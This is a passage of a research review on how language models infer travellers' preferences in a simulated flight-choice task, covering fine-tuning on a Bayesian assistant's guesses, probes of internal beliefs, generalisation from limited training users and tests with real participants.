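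A language model's expectations break this symmetry. Before seeing any choices, Gemini 1.5 Pro expected users to favour cheap, short and early flights, so a search for its failures could begin with users who want the opposite. The users the Bayesian Assistant serves worst may be a poor place to start searching for a language model's failures, because the Bayesian Assistant's accuracy barely declined as users' preferences moved further from its prior expectations.

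Any search for the worst result also tends to select results that are low by chance. Three repetitions with 100 test sets each give 300 recommendations per user after the final round. If the true accuracy were 60% for all 1,000 users, each user's measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, and the lowest would be about 51%. The experimenter therefore has to retest the lowest-scoring users on new option sets and use only the new results to estimate their true accuracy.

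## Experiments with simulated users

In the main version of the flight task, Qiu and colleagues did not have to sample users. They tested all 624, with three different sets of interactions for each. The Bayesian Assistant matched the user's pick 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. The eight language models did much worse:

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
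| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Random guessing would score about 33%. Five of the eight models gained three points or fewer between the first round and the fifth. The best, Llama 3 70B, needed five rounds to reach the accuracy that the Bayesian Assistant had after one. All eight date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

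The Bayesian Assistant's remaining mistakes come mostly from a lack of evidence, since five rounds are too few to identify every user.

### Knowing a preference and acting on it

A language model can recommend the wrong flight because it misjudges the user's preferences, or because it judges them fairly well but fails to pick the flight that fits them. To separate these failures, Qiu and colleagues asked each model to rate the user's preferences feature by feature. A program then recommended the flight that scored highest under those ratings. This raised accuracy after five rounds from 37% to 48% for Gemma 2 9B, from 42% to 50% for GPT-4.1 Mini and from 51% to 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. For Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy fell from 37% to 34%. Three of these four models had therefore learned more about the user than their own recommendations showed.

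In another test, Gemma 2 9B received the Bayesian Assistant's posterior in words, so it no longer had to infer anything, but its own recommendations were right only 38% of the time. When the program used Gemma's ratings instead, accuracy reached 62%.

Other changes to the set-up helped just as little. Gemma scored 39% when it was told to reason step by step, and 36% when it was given numbers between 0 and 1 instead of times and prices. It still scored 37% after 30 rounds instead of five, so the low score was not just due to too few rounds. Van Steenkiste and Linzen explain that untrained models often rely on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

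### Training on guesses and on answers

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the smaller models, which means that they trained them further on examples of the task. They generated ten five-round interactions for each of the 624 users, or 6,240 examples in all. In one version of the examples, the assistant always recommends the flight that the user goes on to pick. They call this oracle teaching. In the other version, called Bayesian teaching, the assistant recommends whatever the Bayesian Assistant would, which is often wrong in the early rounds. Accuracy after five rounds was:

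| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

All three models gained 13 to 15 points more from training on the guesses than from training on the answers. The test used new flights, but its users had the same 624 reward functions as in training.

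Qiu and colleagues had expected this because they thought a model that imitates educated guesses learns to stay uncertain and revise its beliefs. The worked example with price and duration shows how this could happen. After two rounds, three preferences each had a probability of 1/3, and the next option set offered a cheaper flight and a faster one. Two of the three possible users would take the cheaper flight. A model trained on answers therefore sees the same history followed by different choices, and it can't tell from the history which one will follow. The Bayesian Assistant recommends the cheaper flight every time, so a model can learn to predict that recommendation from the history.

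With enough examples, training on answers should work too, because the model would learn that the cheaper flight is right two times out of three and recommend it. But a history of several rounds almost never repeats in 6,240 examples, so the model has to generalise from single answers that partly depend on chance. This may not be the whole explanation, because Qiu and colleagues also tried larger training sets and saw no significant improvement.

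They tested two less interesting explanations, both with Gemma 2 9B. One is that occasional errors in the training examples are useful in themselves, because they stop a model from memorising. The Bayesian Assistant is wrong about 40% of the time over the five rounds, so they took the correct answers and replaced 40% of them with a wrong flight chosen at random. Gemma reached 45% accuracy after training on these answers, compared with 61% when all the answers were correct. The random errors did harm, so the Bayesian Assistant's errors must be useful because they are reasonable given the evidence.

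The other explanation is that the guesses contain information about the test population, because the Bayesian Assistant's uniform prior matches that population. To check this, Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma on guesses from assistants with two other priors. Gemma scored 71% with a prior based on its own initial expectations and 66% with a prior based on the opposite expectations. The correct prior therefore added five to ten points, but Gemma still scored higher after training on guesses from a badly wrong prior than after training on the correct answers.

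### Unusual users

After training on either guesses or answers, Gemma no longer did worse with users whose preferences were far from its initial expectations. If anything, its accuracy rose slightly with distance, by 1.5 points per unit after training on guesses and 0.6 after training on answers, compared with 1.0 for the Bayesian Assistant. The mix of typical and unusual users in a test should therefore affect a trained model's average accuracy much less than an untrained model's.

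The spread in accuracy between users narrowed over the rounds for the Bayesian Assistant and the trained models, because more evidence helps most where the initial guess was poor. It stayed about the same for the untrained models. Qiu and colleagues examined one interaction in detail, in which the user's tastes were far from Gemma's initial guess. The Bayesian Assistant also started with a poor guess but moved towards the right reward function within a few rounds, while Gemma kept giving high probability to reward functions that the user's choices had already ruled out.

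### Users who make mistakes

To imitate human inconsistency, Qiu and colleagues made the simulated users pick one of the worse flights with a fixed probability, which they call the noise level. Every assistant became less accurate as noise rose. But at noise levels between 10% and 60%, the Gemma model trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses did better than the Bayesian Assistant itself.

The Bayesian Assistant treats every user as a strict maximiser, so a single slip permanently rules out the user's true reward function. At a noise level of 10%, the user makes no slips in five rounds only 59% of the time, and at 30% only 17%. An exact assistant could allow for mistakes. Given a 10% error rate, with errors split equally between the two worse flights, a slip would make the true reward function 18 times less probable relative to one that predicted the pick, and later picks could offset that.

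The trained model therefore beat an exact calculation that was misspecified, meaning it rested on a wrong assumption. It might not beat one that allows for mistakes. Even so, a designer who does not know how often users make mistakes may prefer an assistant that performs reasonably well whether or not they do.

No assistant can learn much near the top of this range. When the noise level is two thirds, the user picks all three flights equally often, so the picks contain no information. At a noise level of 60%, each pick provides at most about 0.01 bits, compared with about 1.0 at 10% and 1.58 with no noise.

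*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) shows how slowly even a well-specified assistant can learn from softmax choosers. The assistant must decide which language model should answer each user's questions. The experiment simulates 200 users with tastes drawn from an estimated distribution. In each comparison, a user sees two answers and picks one or rejects both. The assistant updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the same distribution as its prior and the correct formula for the choices. After ten comparisons, it had closed 29% of the gap to a system that knows each user's tastes.

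### More informative option sets

Random option sets limit what even a perfect assistant can learn in five rounds. Qiu and colleagues measured how much by selecting option sets for their informativeness. They defined the gain from a pick as the increase in the log probability of the user's true reward function:

gain = ln P(true weights | all picks including this one) − ln P(true weights | earlier picks)

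They drew 5,000 candidate option sets, calculated each one's gain for the Bayesian Assistant and kept a set with the gain they wanted. After five rounds, an average gain of 0.2 per round raises the probability of the true reward function from 1/624 (0.16%) to 0.4%, while an average gain of 1.2, near the top of their range, raises it to about 65%.

With the most informative option sets, the Bayesian Assistant was almost always right. Untrained Gemma did no better with informative sets than with uninformative ones. Both trained versions improved up to a point as the sets became more informative, but the version trained on guesses kept improving for longer and reached higher accuracy.

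An assistant could not use this method, because the gain depends on the user's true weights, which only the experimenter knows, so it would have to use the expected gain instead. Still, the experiment shows that most of the Bayesian Assistant's errors in the standard task come from the flights it happens to see. Better questions help the language models only after the models have learned to use the answers.

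### Inside the trained models

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined the internal workings of the same trained models, mainly the versions of Gemma. They first measured how often each version recommended the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant. The version trained on guesses did so 84% of the time and the version trained on answers 69%, while Gemma without this training was close to chance.

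The trained versions also disagreed with the Bayesian Assistant in different ways. When the version trained on guesses made a different recommendation, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Bayesian Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last choice. In the same situation, the version trained on answers gave them 48% and 26%. The version trained on guesses was also better at being unsure when the Bayesian Assistant was.

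Tsvilodub and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity, to find out what the models represented about the user. Gemma processes text in 42 successive layers, and the user's preferences became readable between about layers 15 and 25. The probes' estimates matched the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs more closely in the version trained on guesses. Probes on untrained Gemma recovered almost nothing.

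A model might contain a belief about the user without using it, so Tsvilodub and colleagues edited the beliefs and checked whether the recommendations changed. For example, they averaged the model's internal activity over 500 examples in which the Bayesian Assistant was most confident that the user liked long flights, then blended this average into the model's activity in a new conversation. They scored each model on how often it changed or kept its recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant would have. A model that ignored the edits would score 50%. The version trained on guesses scored 77%, and the version trained on answers scored 52%.

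They also swapped beliefs between the two versions. The version trained on answers rose from 52% to 61% when given the other version's beliefs, still below the 77% that the version trained on guesses reached with its own. The version trained on guesses fell to 61% when given the beliefs of the version trained on answers.

Another test separates how good a model's beliefs are from how well the model uses them. A program took the beliefs that the probes had read and recommended the flight with the highest expected reward. With beliefs from the model trained on guesses, the program agreed with the Bayesian Assistant 86% of the time, two points more than that model did by itself. With beliefs from the model trained on answers, it agreed 78% of the time, nine points more than that model did by itself. Of the 15-point gap between the two models, about eight points therefore come from the worse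 beliefs of the model trained on answers, and seven from its worse use of them.

The trained model does not seem to follow the textbook method of updating round by round, in which each posterior becomes the next prior. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked parts of the model's access to the earlier conversation, forcing it either to update this way or to combine all the rounds at the end. Agreement fell from 84% to 56% when it had to update round by round and to 68% when it had to combine the rounds at the end, which suggests that its own method is closer to the latter.

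Llama 3 8B gave similar results when a program used its beliefs, with gains of three and ten points. With Qwen 2.5 7B, however, editing the model's beliefs had almost no effect on its recommendations, and the program improved on the two trained versions by similar amounts, seven and six points. Training on guesses also made Qwen more accurate, but these methods do not show that it worked in the same way.

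### Inferring a type and predicting a rating

The gap between knowing and acting also appears in a film-rating task. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model read a description of four user types, fitted to real ratings from the MovieLens website, and then saw 50 ratings by a simulated user of one type. It had to identify the user's type and predict a rating for another film. The films had no titles, so the models could not rely on information about them from training data.

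Identifying one of four equally likely types takes two bits, far less than the 9.1 needed for the flight task, and 50 ratings are plenty of evidence. The larger models were better at identifying the type. Samanta and colleagues measured how far each model's probabilities were from the exact Bayesian ones, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap). From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the distance fell from 61 to 45 for the user's type but rose from 28 to 53 for the predicted rating. The distance for the predicted rating was highest, at 66, for the largest Qwen model.

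The exact calculation used the full distribution of each type's ratings, while the models were given only averages, so some distance between the two was inevitable. This does not explain why the distance grew with model size, but overconfidence might. In a simpler task with a biased coin, the larger models' predictions were often too close to 0 or 1.

By this measure, a confident prediction can be far from the Bayesian one even when both have the same average rating. Suppose the exact calculation gives a film four stars with a probability of 40%, and three or five stars with 30% each. A model that is certain of four stars predicts the same average, but its distance is 60. Measured by the error in the average rating instead, most models improved or leveled off as they were given more ratings. Telling them which type they had just inferred helped some of them further, though unevenly.

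### Tests of newer models

The flight results come from models that were not trained to reason at length before answering, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how reasoning models would do. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* gives some reason to expect reasoning models to do better. It compares people and a broad set of recent models with the best possible strategy in a task where they gather evidence and then draw a conclusion. Extended reasoning greatly improved the conclusions but helped much less with choosing what evidence to gather. The failure of step-by-step prompting with Gemma 2 9B may therefore be a poor guide to how newer models would do. A newer model that can run code could also list the 624 candidates and do the exact update itself.

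Newer models still struggle when the task is less structured. *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations* (2025) tests GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which now have successors, on ten rounds of product recommendations. The models beat simple baselines but fell well below the best achievable score, and none improved from one round to the next. They could ask the customer questions, but they didn't ask more as the rounds went on. The lack of improvement resembles the flight results, although here the models also had to decide what to ask.

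*PersonaChatBench* (2026) includes a travel task in which a language-model simulator plays the customer. GPT-5.5 chose a flight in 19 of its 67 first replies, before the customer had stated any preference. Eleven of these flights were wrong, five were acceptable and three the best available. Some of the haste was reasonable, because the customer's opening message asked for the cheapest option that met their preferences without saying what those were. In one case the model picked a $280 Southwest flight, and the customer then said they wanted American Airlines and lounge access.

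Language models may be more useful for supplying a prior than for updating it. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) takes its prior from a language model and updates it with Bayes' rule. On data sets of choices about things like cars and beer, this method was never significantly worse than showing the choices to the language model and asking for a prediction. On four of the data sets, the language model alone fell further behind as it saw more choices, by up to 17 points. The advantage of a good prior shrank as choices accumulated, and on three data sets the accuracy advantage disappeared after a single choice.

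### How the measure changes the verdict

An experimenter who knows the true reward function can judge an assistant in several ways. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) reviews the measures used for robots that learn what people want. Some compare the estimated reward weights with the true ones, for example by the angle between them. Others measure how much reward the user gets when the robot acts on its estimate. Predictive measures test how well the estimate predicts the user's choices. Only predictive measures also work for real people, because nobody knows their true weights.

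These measures can rank the same assistants differently. Suppose a user has weights of −1 on price and −0.5 on duration. One assistant concludes that the user cares only about price, with weights (−1, 0). Another concludes that the user cares equally about both, with weights (−0.5, −0.5). Each recommends a flight from three pairs, written as (price, duration):

| Option set | User's pick | Price-only assistant | Equal-concern assistant |
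|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.6) or (0.5, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.6) | right | wrong, loses 0.05 |
| (0.2, 0.7) or (0.4, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.7) | right | wrong, loses 0.05 |
| (0.4, 0.8) or (0.5, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.3) | wrong, loses 0.15 | right |

The price-only assistant correctly predicts two of the three picks, and the equal-concern assistant predicts only one. But the user loses more reward with the price-only assistant (0.15, compared with 0.10), and its weights are further from the true ones (27 degrees, compared with 18).

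Wilde and Alonso-Mora found that such conflicts are common. In three robot tasks, they drew 100 random sets of weights and treated each as an estimate of every other. The correlation between the accuracy of the weights and the reward earned averaged 0.41 to 0.45, and for individual users and situations it ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. Reward in one situation also did not reliably predict reward in another. That correlation averaged below 0.5 in two tasks, but 0.80 in the third, in which a robot serves drinks.

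They also prove that nearly perfect weights can still lead to an unlimited loss of reward. This cannot happen in the flight task, because every feature lies between 0 and 1. With four features, the loss from a recommendation is at most twice the distance between the estimated and true weights. An assistant with almost the right weights can still mispredict a choice between flights with nearly equal rewards, but the user will lose little reward from the mistake.

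Qiu and colleagues measure accuracy on 100 new option sets, so the result doesn't depend on a single situation, but a trivial mistake counts the same as a serious one. In one case, accuracy also depended on how the model gave its answer. They trained one version of Gemma to state the user's preferences instead of recommending flights. It scored 79% when a program turned its stated preferences into recommendations, but only 55% when it recommended flights itself. Training on both kinds of example raised the accuracy of its own recommendations to 78%, close to the Bayesian Assistant's 81%.

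Tsvilodub and colleagues mainly measure a model's agreement with the Bayesian Assistant. A model can agree perfectly and still fail the user, because it would repeat all of the Bayesian Assistant's mistakes. When the researchers replaced one of the user's picks in the first rounds with a random one, the Bayesian Assistant's own accuracy fell from 81% to 68%. With three random picks, it fell to 42%.

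### What an exact optimum makes possible

A model that scores 76% on the flight task is about five points below the Bayesian Assistant, which updates exactly. This comparison is possible because the list of candidates is short and the experimenter knows both the distribution of users and how they choose. Without the comparison, a score of 76% could mean either that the model ignores a quarter of the evidence or that no model could do better with the same evidence. The same control over the task lets researchers give a model the right beliefs, or training examples with a chosen kind of error, and see what changes, which they could not do with records of real bookings.

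The Bayesian Assistant is optimal only for the simulated users that the experimenter chose. It stopped being the best when the noise experiment changed how those users made their choices. Changing the mix of preferences can matter as much. Untrained Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to about 60% when Qiu and colleagues gave the simulated users only preferences that human participants had reported. An assistant's score with users who have uniformly distributed preferences and always pick the option they like best is therefore a poor forecast of how well it would serve real travellers, and could be too high or too low.

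Some users may not have a fixed reward function to infer. *Beyond expert users* (2026) simulates shoppers who discover what matters to them only as they look at products, as a first-time buyer might. The assistant has up to five turns to help, and it succeeds if the shopper chooses the product that suits them best. Leading language models often failed, even though the simulated shoppers never forgot or changed a preference once formed. An assistant that watched only such a shopper's early picks would be trying to infer weights the shopper had not yet formed.

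## Training on some users and serving others

The fine-tuned models in the flight task were trained and tested on the same 624 reward functions. Their high scores could mean that they had learned to infer preferences in general, or only that they had learned to identify which of those 624 functions a user had. The difference matters for an assistant trained on a limited set of simulated users, because real users may want things that none of the simulated users wanted.

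*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) makes a similar distinction between learning a new task and recovering one from training. A trained model learns in context when it picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. In the flight task, the examples are the user's earlier picks.

### Two priors an assistant could learn

Suppose an assistant trains on only two users. One cares only about price, with weights (−1, 0), and the other only about duration, with weights (0, −1). The assistant could learn a narrow prior, in which these are the only possible users and each has a probability of one half, or a broad prior, in which every combination of weights is possible.

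The narrow prior works better for the two familiar users, because a single choice between a cheap flight and a fast one is enough to tell them apart. An assistant with the broad prior has to separate 16 distinct preferences on the five-level scale, which takes at least four choices, each between two flights.

A new user cares twice as much about price as about duration, with weights (−1, −0.5). If the assistant with the narrow prior allows for occasional mistakes, it treats this user's faster picks as mistakes and becomes increasingly confident that only price matters. The price-only weights are 27 degrees from the user's, so the assistant will be wrong on about 15% of pairs, however many picks it sees. The assistant with the broad prior approaches the right weights as it sees more picks.

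A test on only the training users would therefore favour the narrow prior. The main flight test could not distinguish the narrow prior from a prior over the whole space, because the two are identical when training includes all 624 users.

### From flights to hotels and shopping

Qiu and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models on tasks outside the training data. The closest to the training task was the flight task with two to eight features. Training had covered only four features, so the larger versions included unfamiliar ones, such as the number of bags. Nearly all the eight-feature users were also new. The 624 training users correspond to eight-feature users who don't care about the four new features, and a random sample of 1,000 eight-feature users contains one or two of those.

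Even the Bayesian Assistant becomes less accurate as features are added, because it has to infer more weights from five picks. Qiu and colleagues therefore compared each model's improvement over untrained Gemma with the Bayesian Assistant's. By this measure, the fine-tuned models did only moderately worse with eight features than with four. Training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses still worked clearly better than training on correct answers.

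A model that ignored the new features would probably have lost more. If the Bayesian Assistant matches 64% of eight-feature users' picks and all eight features matter equally on average, an assistant that inferred the four familiar weights just as well but ignored the other four would match about 53%. It would lose about a third of the Bayesian Assistant's advantage over random guessing. The models therefore seem to have made some use of features that were absent from their training.

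In the hotel task, each option has a distance to downtown, a price, a rating and a level of amenities. The three models trained on guesses scored between 59% and 66% after five rounds, while a Bayesian Assistant for hotels scored 81%, the same as for flights. The hotel users have the same 624 sets of weights as the flight users, so the task tests whether the models can apply what they learned to new descriptions, not whether they can serve users with new combinations of weights. The change of subject alone lowered Gemma's score by about ten points.

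The web shopping task is further from the original. It uses real products from 100 categories, and each product has a title and a description. A user has a random set of goals, such as a machine-washable shirt in size XL, and a program scores each product by how well its text matches those goals. No short list of weights describes these users, so Qiu and colleagues could not build a Bayesian Assistant for them. Models they trained directly on a similar amount of shopping data scored 81% to 84%, compared with 69% to 73% for the models trained on guesses about flights.

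Gemma's results on the two tasks were:

| Task | Untrained | Trained on correct answers for flights | Trained on guesses for flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

Training on flights seems to have taught the models more than just to pay attention to earlier picks, which untrained Gemma hardly did. Both kinds of training would have taught that, yet the version of Gemma trained on guesses did 12 points better at shopping than the other trained version. Qwen's results are weaker evidence, because the difference between its two trained versions at shopping was not statistically significant.

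All these models trained on every possible four-feature user, so their results cannot show how well a model would do after training on, say, 50 of the 624.

### How many training users are enough

The best evidence on sparse training comes from a simpler problem with the same mathematics. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict numbers. Each task has a hidden weight vector w, and the model sees up to 16 examples of the form:

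y = w · x + noise

In terms of flights, the weight vector w represents a user, x lists an option's features, and y is the slightly noisy score the user gives that option. The main experiments used eight dimensions, so each option had eight features. Raventós and colleagues drew a fixed number of weight vectors at random, trained a transformer on only those, and tested it on new ones.

They compared the transformer with two exact Bayesian calculations. One uses a prior limited to the training vectors:

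estimate = Σ wᵢ · exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the total squared error of training vector wᵢ on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The estimate is an average of the training vectors that gives more weight to those that fit. The other calculation, ridge regression, uses a normal prior over all possible vectors:

estimate = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the options the model has seen, y lists their scores, and I is the identity matrix. The term σ²I pulls the weights towards zero when there are few examples.

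With up to about 64 training vectors, the transformer behaved like the calculation limited to those vectors. It did very well on them and poorly on new ones. With more training vectors, it behaved more like ridge regression, and with about 32,000 it did as well as ridge regression on new vectors, including ones halfway between two training vectors.

Raventós and colleagues locate the threshold by training the model on more examples of the same weight vectors. With fewer than about 16,000 vectors, the extra examples made the transformer behave more like the narrow calculation. With more than about 32,000, they made it behave more like ridge regression, even though the narrow calculation would have scored better on the training data. If the same holds for assistants, collecting more conversations with the same few simulated users could make an assistant worse at serving new ones.

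The threshold rose slowly with the number of dimensions:

| Dimensions | Approximate threshold | Candidates on the five-level scale | Typical angle from a new vector to the nearest training vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16,000 | 390,624 | 18 degrees |
| 16 | 33,000 | 150 billion | 34 degrees |
| 32 | 66,000 | 2 × 10²² | 48 degrees |

Each doubling of the dimensions roughly doubled the threshold but squared the number of candidates. The angles in the last column, which follow from the formula for spherical caps, show that the transformers did not need a training vector close to every new one. With about a million training vectors in 32 dimensions, the nearest one is typically 43 degrees from a new vector, yet the transformer's predictions stayed close to those of ridge regression. The distance to the nearest sampled user may therefore be a poor guide to what a model can learn from a training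 sample, although it is useful for judging what a test sample covers.

The threshold also depends on the model. A smaller transformer needed only about 2,000 to 4,000 vectors, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. A larger network can probably memorise more vectors before it has to learn a general method. Weight decay, a training technique that keeps a network's parameters small, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse.

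### How different the training users must be

Many training users may not help if they are all alike. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied how widely the training vectors were spread. Each vector had ten dimensions and length 1, so it was a point on a sphere. The training vectors all came from a spherical cap, the region within a given angle of a fixed centre. They then tested the model at every distance from the centre, up to almost the opposite side of the sphere.

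Transformers trained on caps with an angle below about 120 degrees did well only inside the cap. With wider caps, they did about equally well everywhere, including in directions absent from training. The transition stayed near 120 degrees when Goddard and colleagues changed the number of dimensions or layers, but it moved to about 135 degrees with noise in the scores.

These caps are wide. A cap of 120 degrees contains 75% of all directions in three dimensions and 94% in ten, so the models generalised to a small part of the sphere, though it was the part furthest from the directions they were trained on.

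For flights, the users who prefer cheap flights are exactly those within 90 degrees of the traveller who cares only about low prices. A cap of 120 degrees also includes users who mildly prefer expensive flights. If the result carries over, a model trained only on users who prefer cheap flights would do badly with users who prefer expensive ones.

A realistic training population could be even narrower. Travellers who want low values of all four features, or don't care about some of them, all lie within 60 degrees of the traveller who cares equally about all four. A uniform population gives a poor estimate of average accuracy in practice, but it might be a better training set because it includes implausible users, such as people who like long and expensive flights.

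However, with few examples, transformers trained on wide caps did no better than ordinary least squares, a standard method that assumes nothing about where the weights lie. Transformers trained on narrow caps predicted new vectors from the same cap better than least squares did. An assistant that has only five picks to learn from may therefore serve typical customers better, and unusual ones worse, if it trains on typical users.

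Goddard and colleagues also varied the width of the cap and the number of training vectors, from four to 2,048. With too few vectors, the models failed even on new vectors inside the cap. With more, they succeeded inside it, and with many vectors from a wide enough cap, they succeeded everywhere. A somewhat narrower cap could be enough if it contained more vectors. Some models succeeded everywhere with 2,048 vectors or fewer, well below the main threshold of Raventós and colleagues. However, Goddard and colleagues looked for a low error, while Raventós and colleagues looked for the point at which more data stops favouring the training vectors.

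Goddard and colleagues cite experiments by Hill and co-authors in which transformers failed when the test vectors were at right angles to all the training vectors. In the eight-feature flight task, the equivalent users are those who care only about the four new features. They make up 0.16% of all users, so failing completely on them would barely change the average that Qiu and colleagues report. Language models might still serve these users because, unlike transformers trained only on numbers, they have learned from ordinary text what a bag or a cancellation policy is.

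### From scores to picks

Another experiment by Goddard and colleagues used data closer to choices. Each example gave a yes or no instead of a score, depending on whether w · x was positive. If x is the difference in features between two flights, the answer shows which one a strict maximiser would pick. The transformers again went from working only inside the cap to working everywhere when the cap reached about 135 degrees. This is good evidence that varied training users are needed for choices as well as scores.

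The numbers are much less certain to carry over. These models were given up to 50 examples, compared with five picks in the flight task. A pick also provides less information than a score. In the eight-dimensional experiments of Raventós and colleagues, the first score provides about 2.5 bits about the weights, while a pick among three flights provides at most 1.58. Their models also started from random parameters, whereas Gemma started with a prior about what travellers want. These experiments therefore don't establish how many simulated users a language model needs.

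A model might also need fewer training users if it learns from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses. The transformers in both studies learned from the true scores or answers, which resembles training on the user's actual picks. The Bayesian Assistant's guesses also reflect its prior over all 624 users. Suppose the training users care only about price or only about duration. After one of them picks a cheap flight, the Bayesian Assistant's next recommendation still allows for the possibility that the user cares about both. A model that imitates these recommendations could therefore learn about users who never appear in its training data. This is a conjecture, since Qiu and colleagues always trained on the full set.

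An experimenter could test whether the variety of training users matters by training one model on the 250 users who prefer cheap flights and another on 250 users drawn at random from all 624. Both models would then serve users who prefer expensive flights and were in neither training set. The number of training users would be the same, so any large difference in how well the models serve these users would come from how widely the training users vary. Repeating the experiment with correct answers instead of guesses would show whether the guesses make up for missing users.

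### From synthetic users to real people

Developers of personalised chatbots face the same problem on a larger scale, because few data sets record many choices by the same person. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) used language models to generate more than a million preferences of synthetic users. They then trained a language model to tailor its response to a user's new question, based on a few of that user's earlier choices between two answers.

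The evaluation covered up to 1,500 synthetic users and three tasks: writing reviews, explaining things at the right level of education, and answering general questions. If personalisation didn't help, the personalised model would win about half of its comparisons with an unpersonalised one. It won 87% of the automated comparisons, and 70% in a controlled study where real people judged answers to general questions.

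Singh and colleagues found that transfer to real people depended on two properties of the synthetic data. The data had to be diverse, so they asked a language model for several viewpoints on each question and generated answers from those, which produced more variety than repeated sampling. Each simulated user also had to be consistent, so they added detail to any vague user description until it settled which answer the user would prefer.

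The number of users is not a good measure of this diversity. In the review task, users differ only in whether they want positive or negative reviews and short or long ones, so there are four combinations of preferences however many users there are.

Singh and colleagues also point out that N choices between two answers can distinguish at most 2^N users. They chose this limited evidence because they expected a model that relies on it to transfer better from synthetic users to real ones than a model that can use a user's whole history.

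In one version of the method, the model first writes a description of the user and then uses it to answer. According to Singh and colleagues, this version performs as well as a model given the user's true description. Untrained Gemma, by contrast, made little use of the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs when given them in words.

The 87% is an average over three tasks with an automated judge, while the 70% comes from people judging a single task, so the difference between them doesn't isolate how much worse the model does with real people. We also can't tell from either figure how many synthetic users the training needed. But the 70% does show that a model can learn something useful about real people's tastes from synthetic users.

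## Experiments with people as users and as assistants

Simulated users follow one reward function without error, and a uniform sample gives every reward function the same chance. Qiu and colleagues checked both assumptions against real people. They recruited 500 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to play the user in the flight task.

Each participant first rated their own preference for each of the four features on a five-point scale. For price, 1 meant a strong preference for cheaper flights, 3 meant no strong preference and 5 meant a strong preference for more expensive ones. The five points on the scale correspond to the five possible values of a weight, so each participant's four ratings define a reward function.

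The participants then chose one of three flights in each of five rounds. Qiu and colleagues told them to choose in line with their ratings and required them to think for at least 30 seconds before each choice. Ten people worked through each of 50 lists of flights. People may pay less attention towards the end, so the researchers also tested the assistants on three shuffled versions of each person's rounds.

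### Choices that do not match the ratings

The participants picked the flight that scored highest under their own ratings only about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. About 40% of the participants matched their ratings in at least four of the five rounds. If everyone had the same 60% chance of a match in every round, only about 34% would have done so, so matches must have been more likely for some people, or for some lists of flights, than for others.

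The Bayesian Assistant and the trained models did substantially worse with these participants than with simulated users. Even an assistant that knew and relied on a participant's ratings would match only 60% of their picks. Each pick also provides less information about the stated reward function. If a pick matches the ratings 60% of the time, and the two other flights are equally likely otherwise, it provides at most 0.21 bits, compared with 1.58 bits from a user who never errs.

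Inconsistency especially hurts the Bayesian Assistant, which treats every pick as error-free. If the pick in each round has a 60% chance of matching the participant's stated reward function, that function would still be among the assistant's candidates after four rounds for only 13% of participants. The models trained on the assistant's guesses predicted people's picks better than the assistant did, as they had with simulated users who made mistakes. They also consistently outperformed the models trained on correct answers.

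A choice that contradicts a person's ratings can still be right for them. Someone who gives both cheap flights and short flights the strongest rating gets weights of (−1, −1), even if price matters more to them. Suppose their real weights are (−1, −0.6), and they choose between a flight with price 0.2 and duration 0.7 and another with price 0.5 and duration 0.3. The second flight scores higher with the weights from the ratings (−0.8 against −0.9), but the first scores higher with the real weights (−0.62 against −0.68), so a person who rightly takes the first flight counts as inconsistent.

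The scale also has no rating for a preference for midday departures. Someone with that preference might choose 3 for departure time and then avoid every flight at 6 a.m. or 10 p.m. The 60% therefore combines errors in people's choices with errors in the description of their tastes. Showing people some option sets twice would help separate the two.

### Common tastes

The participants' reward functions clustered. Most people said they preferred cheaper flights, and some combinations of ratings were considerably more common than others. If tastes were spread evenly over the 624 reward functions, 500 people would state about 344 different ones on average, and the most common would probably come up only about five times.

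This clustering helped the untrained language models. Their predictions were good before they had seen any of a person's picks, but did not improve over the rounds. To test whether the mix of tastes was responsible, Qiu and colleagues kept only the simulated users whose reward functions a participant had stated. These users still always chose a flight with the highest reward. Untrained Gemma's accuracy was around 60% for these users, compared with 37% for all 624.

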